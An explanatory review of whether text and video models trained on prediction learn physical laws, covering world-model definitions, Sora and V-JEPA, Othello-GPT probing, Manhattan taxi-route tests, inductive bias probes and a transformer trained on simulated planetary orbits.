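# Do models trained to predict text and video learn physical laws, or must the laws be supplied?

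## What the question asks: prediction, world models and physical laws

In machine learning, a world model is a learned system that represents the state of an environment and how that state changes, including in response to actions. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds such systems, traces the phrase to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with an early engineering version, a control system with an extra module that learned to predict its next inputs from past inputs and actions.

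Large text and video models, which are trained mostly on prediction, revived the idea in a new form. Some researchers hold that a network that predicts well enough must learn how the world works, including its physics. Others hold that people have to build the physics in. The two groups often mean different things by "world model" and "physics", so these terms need to be defined first.

### Three prediction objectives

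In next-token prediction, a network receives the beginning of a sequence and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary) that could come next. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that did come next. If the text reads "She let go of the glass and it fell", training raises the probability of "fell" given the words before it. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. Researchers can also write other data as tokens, such as the successive positions of a planet, and train a network on them in the same way.

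Video diffusion models learn to remove noise from video. In OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the report that introduced the video generator Sora, one network compresses a video into a smaller array of numbers, which the system then cuts into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. A second network receives noisy patches, usually with a text caption, and is trained to output the clean ones. To make a new video, the system starts from random patches, cleans them up step by step and decodes the result into pixels. In flow matching, the usual form of the training loss, the network predicts the direction that leads from the noise to the clean video. A network that has learned how dropped balls usually move will restore a very noisy clip of a dropped ball better than one that hasn't, so its loss will be lower. Restoring the curtains in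 the background accurately also lowers the loss, and the curtains may fill far more patches than the ball.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and founder of the company AMI Labs, has pushed for the remaining objective, latent prediction, because of cases like one he described to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. If you balance a pen upright on your hand and let go, you can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction, and certainly not every pixel of the next frame. If engineers train a network to output one best guess under a squared-error loss, the output with the lowest expected error is an average of all the possible falls, which is a blur. Diffusion avoids the blur by sampling one possible fall. Latent prediction avoids it by predicting an internal representation of the video instead of its pixels. An encoder produces the representation, and a predictor has to work out the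 representation of the whole clip from that of a partly masked version. Details that nobody could predict only add to the error, so training pushes the encoder to leave them out.

That arrangement has an obvious flaw, known as "collapse", in which an encoder that outputs the same numbers for every video makes prediction perfect but useless. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, lists the known remedies. One is distillation, where a second copy of the encoder supplies the targets. Others add a term that forces the representation to carry as much information as possible. The best-known system of this kind is Meta's V-JEPA 2. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, it trained on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels, then on less than 62 hours of robot video to learn what a robot's actions do.

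The word "latent" can be confusing because Sora and V-JEPA both work on compressed numbers rather than raw pixels. A decoder has to rebuild the picture from Sora's numbers, so they must keep the visual detail. V-JEPA's numbers can leave detail out because they aren't used to rebuild the picture.

### The parts of a world model, and what "usable" can mean

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, take the parts of a world model from control theory, where engineers describe a system with two equations:

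ẋ = f(x, u) and y = g(x)

Here x is the state, the quantities that, together with outside influences u, determine what happens next. The transition function f gives the rate at which the state changes, and the readout function g turns the state into something a sensor could record. For a ball in the air, x holds height and velocity, u is any push on the ball, and g is the camera. Under f, the height changes at a rate equal to the velocity, and the velocity changes at a rate equal to gravity plus the push divided by the mass. A control engineer writes f by hand from known physics, while a learned world model replaces it with a network that maps the present state and an action to the next state.

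The learned version also has to estimate the state from recordings, and one frame is not enough. A photograph of a ball shows where it is but not whether it is rising or falling, so the model has to combine several frames. It can then produce a rollout by applying the transition to the estimated state, feeding the result back in, and repeating without new observations. Small errors in one step carry into later ones, a problem that Zidan and colleagues list among the field's persistent difficulties.

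Most video generators have no separate state x. In Wang and colleagues' notation, the "state" of such a model is the whole history of frames, and the transition is the prediction of the next frame from that history. Something like a state may still form in the network's activations. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) therefore distinguishes the state of the world, the video a camera records of it, and whatever state the model represents, which may be only implicit.

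*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a test for whether a network has such an implicit state. In its example, a network in a robot vacuum cleaner receives camera images and drives the motors. The network uses a world model if its computation can be split into a step from the image to the robot's position on a floor plan and a step from that position to the motor commands, and if this split does not follow trivially from the data or the task. The criteria leave the effects of actions to later work. This omission matters for physics, because a good part of what people want from physical laws is to predict the effects of actions, such as pushing an object.

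People who call a world model "usable" may mean any of several abilities, and a system can have one without the others. A tide table accurately forecasts a harbour's tides months ahead, but it can't tell an engineer how a new breakwater would change them. That requires a model that responds correctly to actions. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Rosas, 2026) separates a model of how an environment responds to actions from a model of the joint record of actions and observations. In dashcam footage, for example, the driver brakes in nearly every clip where the light turns red. A model of the joint record can predict those clips very well, but it has had almost no examples from which to learn what happens when the driver doesn't brake.

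A model can help with planning without being able to generate realistic video. DeepMind's MuZero, as Zidan and colleagues recount, reached superhuman play in several domains without access to the rules, using a model that predicts only the quantities its planner needs. World Labs, by contrast, describes video models whose buildings look flawless in a drone shot but fall apart when a user tries to drive through the streets below. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World models*, a review of the technology for robots, propose judging a model by how much it improves action for each unit of computation. The video models World Labs describes would score poorly on that measure.

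### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravitation

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found three rules in records of planetary positions. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, so a planet four times as far out as Earth takes eight years to go round. These rules predict well, and they hold for planets Kepler never saw, such as Neptune.

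Later that century Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = GmM/r²

where m and M are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Add the rule that acceleration is force divided by mass, and Kepler's ellipses come out as a consequence for a single planet going round a star. So do the fall of a stone, the orbit of the Moon and the small tugs that planets give one another, which pull them slightly off their ellipses.

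Kepler's rules and Newton's laws predict next year's position of Mars almost equally well, but their predictions differ when conditions change. If half the Sun's mass vanished overnight, Newton's laws imply that the speed needed to escape the Sun from Earth's distance would drop from about 42 km/s to about 30 km/s. Earth already travels at about that speed, so it would be just able to escape. A forecaster with only Kepler's rules would keep it on the old ellipse. The constant of proportionality in Kepler's third rule does depend on the Sun's mass, but every planet circles the same Sun, so the constant is the same for all of them and nothing in a table of planets connects it with mass.

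Kepler's ellipse is a regularity, a pattern that holds in the recorded conditions and others like them. A physical law is a compact rule for how a system's state changes that also holds in unseen conditions and under interventions, which are changes imposed from outside, such as a push or a different mass. A law need not hold everywhere, only well beyond the conditions that suggested it. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, does not account for a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit that general relativity explains.

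*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reproduces the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which expresses the same distinction in terms of probability. The lowest rung is P(y | x), the probability of y after seeing x. The next is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y after making x happen. The top rung is counterfactuals, such as whether a headache that stopped after an aspirin would have stopped without it. Learning to predict passive recordings trains a model only on the lowest rung, so anything it gets right on the higher rungs has to come from how it generalises. Researchers have tested this generalisation in transformers trained on orbits.

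LeCun doesn't expect every trained predictor to learn a physical law. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he said machine learning can train predictive systems that serve as "phenomenological models". Physicists use this term for descriptions that fit behaviour without deriving it from anything deeper, and Kepler's ellipses are the classic example.

### Ways for physics to get into a model

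Suppose an engineer wants a video model to get a thrown ball right. The engineer can supply the physics in at least five ways.

1. Natural recordings only. The engineer collects footage of people throwing balls and trains on prediction. Gravity is in the data through its effects, and no mass or force ever appears as a number.
2. Simulated videos under the same prediction loss. A physics engine, a program that steps the equations of motion forward in time, produces thousands of throws. The objective stays the same, but the engineer now decides what the data cover, including very heavy balls or lunar gravity.
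3. Force labels. Each clip comes with the force of the throw, which the model either receives as an input or has to output as a target. Readings from touch sensors on a robot's hand can play the same part.
4. Rewards or loss terms that check a law. A program tracks the ball in a generated clip, measures how far its path strays from a parabola, and training lowers that number. Only what the program measures improves directly.
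5. Equations or a simulator inside the model. The transition is the equation of motion itself. The learned parts estimate the starting state and draw the picture.

An engineer can combine them, for example by training on internet footage, adding simulated collisions and finishing with a reward for physically correct motion. That makes "latent or explicit" a matter of degree. A video generator whose only state is its past frames is near the latent end. The models that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) classes as object-centric are more explicit because they represent each entity separately, though a network may still learn how those entities move. The systems that *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) surveys are near the explicit end, because an engine or a program holds the state and a video model only renders it.

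The term "explicit" is used inconsistently. *PROWBench* (2026) cites a system called Code World Model, in which an AI coding agent maintains the state and the rules as a running program. Those rules are fully explicit, though no human need have written them. By contrast, Oh calls a model explicit whenever it has a separate dynamics function, even one made entirely of learned weights, which many physicists would call a black box.

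Engineers who need a working machine tend to combine what a model learns from data with what they build in by hand. In a keynote that 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* transcribes in Chinese, LeCun said that the cars closest to full self-driving rely more on extensive engineering, including explicitly built world models, than on imitating huge amounts of human driving.

### The main positions

OpenAI's 2024 report on its video model Sora is the classic statement of the view that physics emerges from prediction. OpenAI reported that objects persisted while hidden, scenes stayed consistent as the camera moved, and a bitten burger kept its bite marks. It wrote that these abilities developed without any built-in bias for 3D or objects and were "purely phenomena of scale", and concluded that further scaling was a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. It also acknowledged that Sora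 got shattering glass wrong and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The evaluation was qualitative, based on sample clips, and did not measure whether objects fell at the right rate.

*WoW* (2025), a paper on a world model for robots, makes the strongest form of the argument, that minimising prediction error "compels the model to internalize physical laws". This is too strong, because Kepler's rules predict the motion of planets with very low error without containing Newton's law. A more careful claim is that, given a large and varied enough set of videos, the true law is the easiest way to predict all of them. That claim has to be tested, and it could be true for falling balls but false for glass.

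Wang and colleagues point out that when a prompt mentions a falling apple and the apple falls in the generated video, nobody can tell whether the model inferred the fall from the scene or followed the text.

LeCun rejects video generation as a way to build world models. He defines a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation. Its purpose is control. A planner tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one that reaches the goal. In his slides, he says that world models should not be world simulators, digital twins or video generation systems, and that generative prediction does not work for video and other noisy, continuous data. The second claim is hard to accept if it is about picture quality, given what Sora could already produce in 2024. It is much more plausible if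 it is about control, because a robot needs to predict whether a cup will tip, but not how the reflections on it will look.

LeCun and OpenAI disagree mostly about what a model should predict. They are closer than they sound on whether it can learn physics from unlabelled video. In the same slides, LeCun credits V-JEPA with "some level of common sense" acquired from natural video alone. The label-free stage doesn't cover actions, though, and V-JEPA 2 needed hours of robot data to learn those.

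Another group wants physical quantities included in training from the start. Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, argued for this in an interview with 董 (2026), *对话智源王仲远*. Wang said that a video generator will readily produce a herd of flying pigs, and that a robot with such a "brain" might conclude that it can fly too. In Wang's view, a world model should predict the next physical state, whereas a language model predicts the next token. One of Wang's examples makes a good test. A camera films a bottle filling with water beside a clock, turns away, then turns back, and the test is whether the clock has advanced by the right number of seconds. Wang also criticised LeCun's approach, on the grounds that a change in visual representations is not a change in physical state. The academy's own system, Physis, was at version 0.1 in June 2026. Wang called it very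 early and said that teaching a model physical laws was still an unsolved problem.

Robot builders stress the importance of force and touch. 虎嗅网's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026) reports a July 2026 panel in Shanghai where Wang Hao of the company X Square Robot said with about 90% confidence that trying to understand the physical world from video alone, without more physical information, has big problems. Another panellist, Ren Guanghui, described generated clips in which an object sticks to a gripper that never closed on it, and a packed box is empty when it opens. The panellists all work for companies that build robots or the models that run them, so they have a stake in the answer. Wang Hao praised the turn towards training on future states as the thing the field had got right, but doubted that pixels contain enough physical information. A full suitcase and an empty one look the same on film until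 somebody lifts them. Whether the available recordings are enough to determine a quantity like weight is a question of identifiability, which more training on the same footage can't settle.

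## Games and street maps: how much of a hidden state next-token prediction recovers

The list of moves in a board game determines the position of every piece, and a list of turns from a known corner determines where a taxi is. By contrast, a film of a suitcase may not contain enough information to determine its weight. Researchers can train a network on lists of moves or turns without showing it a board or a map, then compare what it has learned with the true state, which a short program can compute. They can also check whether each predicted move is legal.

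Games and street maps are much simpler than the physical world. They have a finite number of states and no noise, and the data determine every quantity in them. We would therefore learn more about video from a failure to recover the state here than from a success.

### Reading and editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

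In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and nothing in the data indicated that the squares form a grid or that discs change colour. On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of possible games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's top-ranked move was illegal 0.02% of the time.

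The researchers then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activations, in this case whether each square is black, white or empty. A linear probe got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong at best, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

A more powerful probe may compute the board state itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probe had failed because of its labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for black on one turn and for white on the next, and its activations encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. With those labels, a linear probe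 classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the activations until the probe reported a board with one square altered, then letting the rest of the network run. If the altered board had, say, nine legal moves, they took the network's nine top-ranked moves and counted the wrong and missing ones. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. These results are strong evidence that the network picks its moves partly from the board that the probes read.

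The result holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same data, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's error rate on the next move was below 0.1%. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 3% and 6%, and were between 22% and 37% for models trained on the much smaller set of human championship games.

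### Many local rules instead of one procedure

Othello-GPT seems to track the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it, rather than updating it one move at a time as a person following the list of moves would. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report from a training programme led by Nanda, describes these rules. In one of them, roughly, if a player plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but it is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The report also identifies 610 neurons that each detect, almost perfectly, a set of board patterns that make one particular move legal.

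Commenters on the report made a good case that the network may still have a real model of the game. Replaying a game takes up to 60 steps in sequence, and the network has eight layers. A transformer also can't reuse the finished board from an earlier move while it computes the current one, because the old board is ready only at the layer where the new one must be ready too. A large collection of rules that run in parallel may therefore be close to the best this architecture can do.

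Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often computes the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that with few empty squares left, it may be possible to predict legal moves without the whole board. Editing the network's internal board still changed its endgame moves, so it seems to use such shortcuts alongside the board.

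### Why legal moves are a weak test

A network can make legal moves without representing the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 will make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

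They proposed two stricter tests, which use long continuations instead of single moves. The compression test uses two different histories that end in the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses histories that end in different states, and the model should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other. The Connect-4 program fails the distinction test completely. Large language models also did badly. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set of small seating puzzles, but when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time.

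A chess model's average accuracy can overstate how reliably it follows the rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models, the best of which made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games. They then tested each model against a program that always played the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The program forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a plain next-token model trained on 10 million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it did so in under 40% of games, but in 86% when each game began with 60 random moves. None of the 24 models always made legal moves.

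They also found that the board they could read from the last layer had almost no connection with the move the model predicted, and that training a model to report the board hardly helped. The models may still use a board in earlier layers, because they read only the last layer, where a network may already have turned the board into a list of moves. The Othello edits began in the middle layers, so the two results need not conflict.

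### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The best-known use of the compression and distinction tests is on a street map. Vafa and colleagues turned New York taxi records into sequences, each with an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as N, NW and E. They trained transformers on shortest paths, shortest paths with noise added to imitate traffic, and random walks. The underlying map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

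The networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But that network scored 0.10 out of 1 on compression and 0.20 on distinction recall, the share of continuations distinguishing two states that it correctly identified. The random-walk network scored 0.50 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall.

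The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding a false street only when a route made no sense on the real map. The drawn map had flyovers across other streets and streets labelled northwest that ran east. The error rate alone doesn't explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes corrupted at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

One test imitated detours by sometimes replacing a network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. That network's training data had hardly any examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn. The network trained on random walks still produced 93% valid routes when the chance was 50%, and 51% when it was 75%. A program with the real map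 would produce only valid routes at every rate.

The same split appears in Othello, where the network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Expert games cover a narrow range of positions, so a network can predict their moves without learning which moves are legal in other positions.

### A reply: a good map, badly used

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found a faithful map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the activations at each intersection to get a direction representing it, then used these directions to read the taxi's position. For 99.6% of intersections, the reading was right at least 90% of the time. They also edited the position represented in the network from one intersection to another. For 94% of the intersections tested, the network's next turn was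 right for the new intersection in more than half of the trials. Given a position and a turn, a linear probe identified the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

The implied map looked so bad because the network's directions for different intersections overlap. It packs about 4,500 intersections into some 244 dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. When the signal for the true position gets weak, a wrong intersection can have a stronger one, and the network then makes a turn that is legal there instead of at the true position. The signal is weakest late in a long ride that is still far from its destination. Such positions make up only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides, but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map. In all 146 pairs of histories that Beckmann and colleagues examined from the compression test, both histories decoded to the correct shared intersection,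 including in the 94 pairs that failed the test.

This is convincing evidence for the map, because the edits changed the network's turns. It explains the failures less fully. When the researchers kept adding the correct position to the activations during a ride, success on their detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Either this repair is crude or something else is wrong too. The reply's defence also doesn't extend to the other networks. In the network trained on shortest paths, only 13% of intersections passed the nine-in-ten mark, and the probe identified the right next corner 24% of the time.

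### The inductive bias probe

All these tests examine a finished network on the task it learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask instead what a network learns next, when it gets a new task and very little data. Many rules fit a few examples, and the one a learner settles on depends on its inductive bias. A network that has organised its knowledge around the board should find it easy to learn new facts about boards. The procedure, which they call an inductive bias probe, works like this:

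1. Choose the state to test for, such as the Othello board.
2. Invent a task by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1. Two histories that lead to the same state always get the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories, and record its answers on histories it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat with 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of unseen histories.

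Nobody scores the answers as right or wrong, because most unseen states have no label to recover. The researchers look only at whether answers agree. Write φ(x) for the state that history x leads to, and m(x) for the fine-tuned network's answer. The two scores are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures whether the network *respects* state, meaning that it gives the same answer to histories that end in the same state. D-IB measures whether it *distinguishes* states. A network can easily score well on one measure alone. One that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB, and one that answers at random does well on D-IB. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

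The researchers ran this test on Othello and on a lattice, a line of five positions along which a marker steps left, steps right or stays put. They tested transformers, two older recurrent networks (the RNN and the LSTM) and the newer Mamba. All but the transformers keep a running memory that they update after each token. After pretraining, the move each network ranked most likely was legal at least 99% of the time.

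| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| RNN, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| RNN, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
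| Mamba, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

On the lattice, pretraining raised both scores for the networks with a running memory, and the LSTM came closest to perfect. The transformer scored lowest of the pretrained networks. On Othello, pretraining the transformer on 20 million games left its R-IB the same as with random weights and lowered its D-IB by about 0.2. The same paper reports that a transformer trained on planetary orbits also did poorly.

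### Merging states that allow the same next moves

If these networks don't extrapolate from the true state, they may extrapolate from something coarser, which Vafa and colleagues suggest is the set of legal next moves. Next-token training rewards a network for distinguishing two states only when the difference affects what comes next, and many different Othello positions allow the same moves.

On this lattice, the token can't step left at position 1 or right at position 5, but it can make all three moves at positions 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a learner treats positions 2, 3 and 4 as one state, and the invented task has the labels below.

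| Position | Legal moves | Label | Answer from a learner that tracks position | Answer from a merging learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | left, stay, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | left, stay, right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | left, stay, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | left, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The merging learner is given two 1s and one 0 for the three middle positions and answers 1 for all three. Its R-IB is perfect, because two histories that end at the same position still get the same answer. Of the ten pairs of different positions, its answers always match in the three from the middle (2–3, 2–4 and 3–4) and match half the time in the other seven, since the labels are random. Overall they match in (3 + 3.5)/10 = 65% of cases, against 50% for the learner that tracks position. Its raw D-IB is therefore 0.35 where the best possible is 0.50, or 0.7 after rescaling.

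To look for this pattern in real networks, the researchers split D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. A network that merged all states with the same legal moves would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second. The transformer scored 0.63 and 0.71 on the lattice, and 0.46 and 0.63 on Othello. Every network tested scored lower on the first part than on the second. So the networks lean towards merging these states, but fall well short of merging them completely. Merging also can't explain the transformer's low R-IB on the lattice, because a merging learner would have a perfect R-IB.

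The tendency is clearer in a separate experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network to output the full Othello board. Even when the network got squares wrong, its predicted board often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

The taxi network has a milder version of the same thing. Beckmann and colleagues sorted its intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. The groups are close together but still separate, which is why the researchers could read individual intersections so accurately. They argue that this arrangement is useful because the network's next turn is still legal when it confuses two intersections in the same group.

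### Why a readable board may not guide new learning

A probe can read the Othello board almost perfectly, yet a similar network learns new facts about boards badly. Both findings can hold because the first test provides far more help. Nanda and colleagues fitted their probe with about 100,000 examples labeled with the correct board, which is enough to separate the board from other information in the activations, such as the order of moves and the stage of the game. In the inductive bias probe, fine-tuning uses 100 examples and no boards. With hundreds of activation values available, many readouts fit 100 labels perfectly, and only some of them depend on the board alone. Training will tend to find readouts that use the strongest features, which after next-token training are likely to be those that determine the next move.

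The probe is a harsh test, though. Its labels are arbitrary, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to get different labels as the same one. A network could represent the board perfectly and still lose points on D-IB by giving similar boards similar answers, which is a reasonable way to generalize. The shortfall in R-IB is better evidence, because similarity between boards can't explain different answers for the same board.

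Pretraining helped more when the tasks were more natural. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to identify which colour had more discs, the pretrained model reached 95.6% accuracy and the one without pretraining 75.4%. Pretraining also helped on two other tasks about where the discs were. Some information about the board clearly carries over, but it is not organised so that a handful of examples is enough to pick it out.

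### What changes the outcome

Across these experiments, varied data made the largest difference. Random games and random walks produced better internal states than expert games or shortest paths. The training objective also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that also learn to predict their own next hidden state, with the goal of forming a "belief state", a summary of everything in the history that bears on the future. Beckmann and colleagues compared this with plain next-token prediction in two small taxi networks. With the extra objective, the linear probe identified the next corner correctly 95% of the time, up from 82%, but success on detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

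Models can also be trained to predict several tokens ahead. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues that this makes a model represent histories more similarly when they lead to the same future, which is the property the compression test measures. Its analysis also shows that when two histories share a later token but need different next tokens, training on one raises the probability of the wrong next token for the other.

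Researchers can also train a network to predict the state directly. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and had some of them predict both the next move and the cube's state. Probes recovered the state more accurately from those networks, which also gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. With a fixed amount of data, the best results came from using only a small part of it to teach the state.

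## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction with and without Newton's law

Unlike Othello boards and street maps, planetary orbits involve physics, and the physics is simple enough that researchers can write down the right answer. Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes copies of a network on small invented tasks and checks whether their answers follow the true state. They also trained a transformer on simulated solar systems to find out whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler's rules do would also learn Newton's law.

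### Ten million simulated solar systems

Each training sequence described one invented solar system with one to ten planets. The star had between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's mass, and each planet had between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 times Earth's distance from the Sun, with shapes typical of known planets around other stars. The researchers recorded the bodies' x and y coordinates weekly in half of the sequences and every six months in the other half, up to 1,000 observations per sequence. The 10 million sequences contained 20 billion tokens, two per observation, and did not include masses, velocities or forces.

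The researchers turned positions into tokens by dividing each axis, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its forecasts for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. A forecast that the planet would stay where it was had a mean squared error about 6,000 times higher than the model's at one step ahead and about 1,000 times higher at 100 steps ahead.

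The simulation included the star's gravity but not the planets' gravity on one another. The researchers could therefore compute each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a fixed ellipse at any time. This method is valid when planets don't attract one another, but it means the training data contain no case in which Kepler's rules and Newton's law disagree. A network could reach the lowest possible loss by fitting ellipses perfectly, without representing force.

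### Fine-tuning the network on forces

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues ran their probe with tasks whose answers were simple functions of that state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical states.

They then tested whether the network could predict the force itself, using the eight planets of the real solar system. They labelled 1% of the points on each orbit with an arrow towards the Sun whose length was proportional to the force, and fine-tuned the network on these labels for 10,000 steps. It predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. To check that the labels were sufficient, they gave the same ones to an "oracle", a simple program with access to the true state. For each point, the oracle finds the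 two labelled points with the most similar states and uses their forces. It predicted the forces well.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems with one planet each. They then ran symbolic regression on the network's predictions, using software to search for a short formula that fit them. The formula could include the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. They repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies.

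| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search on the oracle's predictions returned the true law all five times. The five formulas found for the transformer all describe the same function, because a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions and the samples are random draws from one test set. The table shows that no short formula fits the network's output well, and that the search settled on a different bad fit each time. The network still failed to recover the law, but there is no reason to think that it contains five others. Vafa and colleagues therefore read the formulas too literally when they conclude that the transformer extrapolates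 as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

### A planet's own mass leaves no trace in its path

One objection to the force tests is that no learner could work out the force on a planet from its path alone. The force, GmM/r², grows with the planet's mass m, but the acceleration, GM/r², depends only on the star's mass M and the distance r. If Jupiter, which has 318 times Earth's mass, took Earth's place, the Sun would pull on it 318 times as hard, but it would follow practically the same path.

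A real planet's mass affects the motion of other planets and makes its star wobble. The simulation left out the pull between planets, and most planets cause only a tiny wobble. Earth, for example, moves the Sun by about 0.000003 AU, nearly 5,000 times less than the width of a bin. A network can, however, infer the star's mass from the size of an orbit and the time the planet takes to complete it.

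The objection doesn't apply to the force arrows for the real solar system, because the researchers rescaled the forces on each orbit so that the longest arrow had length 1, which removes both masses. The network needed only the direction of the Sun and the relative distance, which it could get from the positions.

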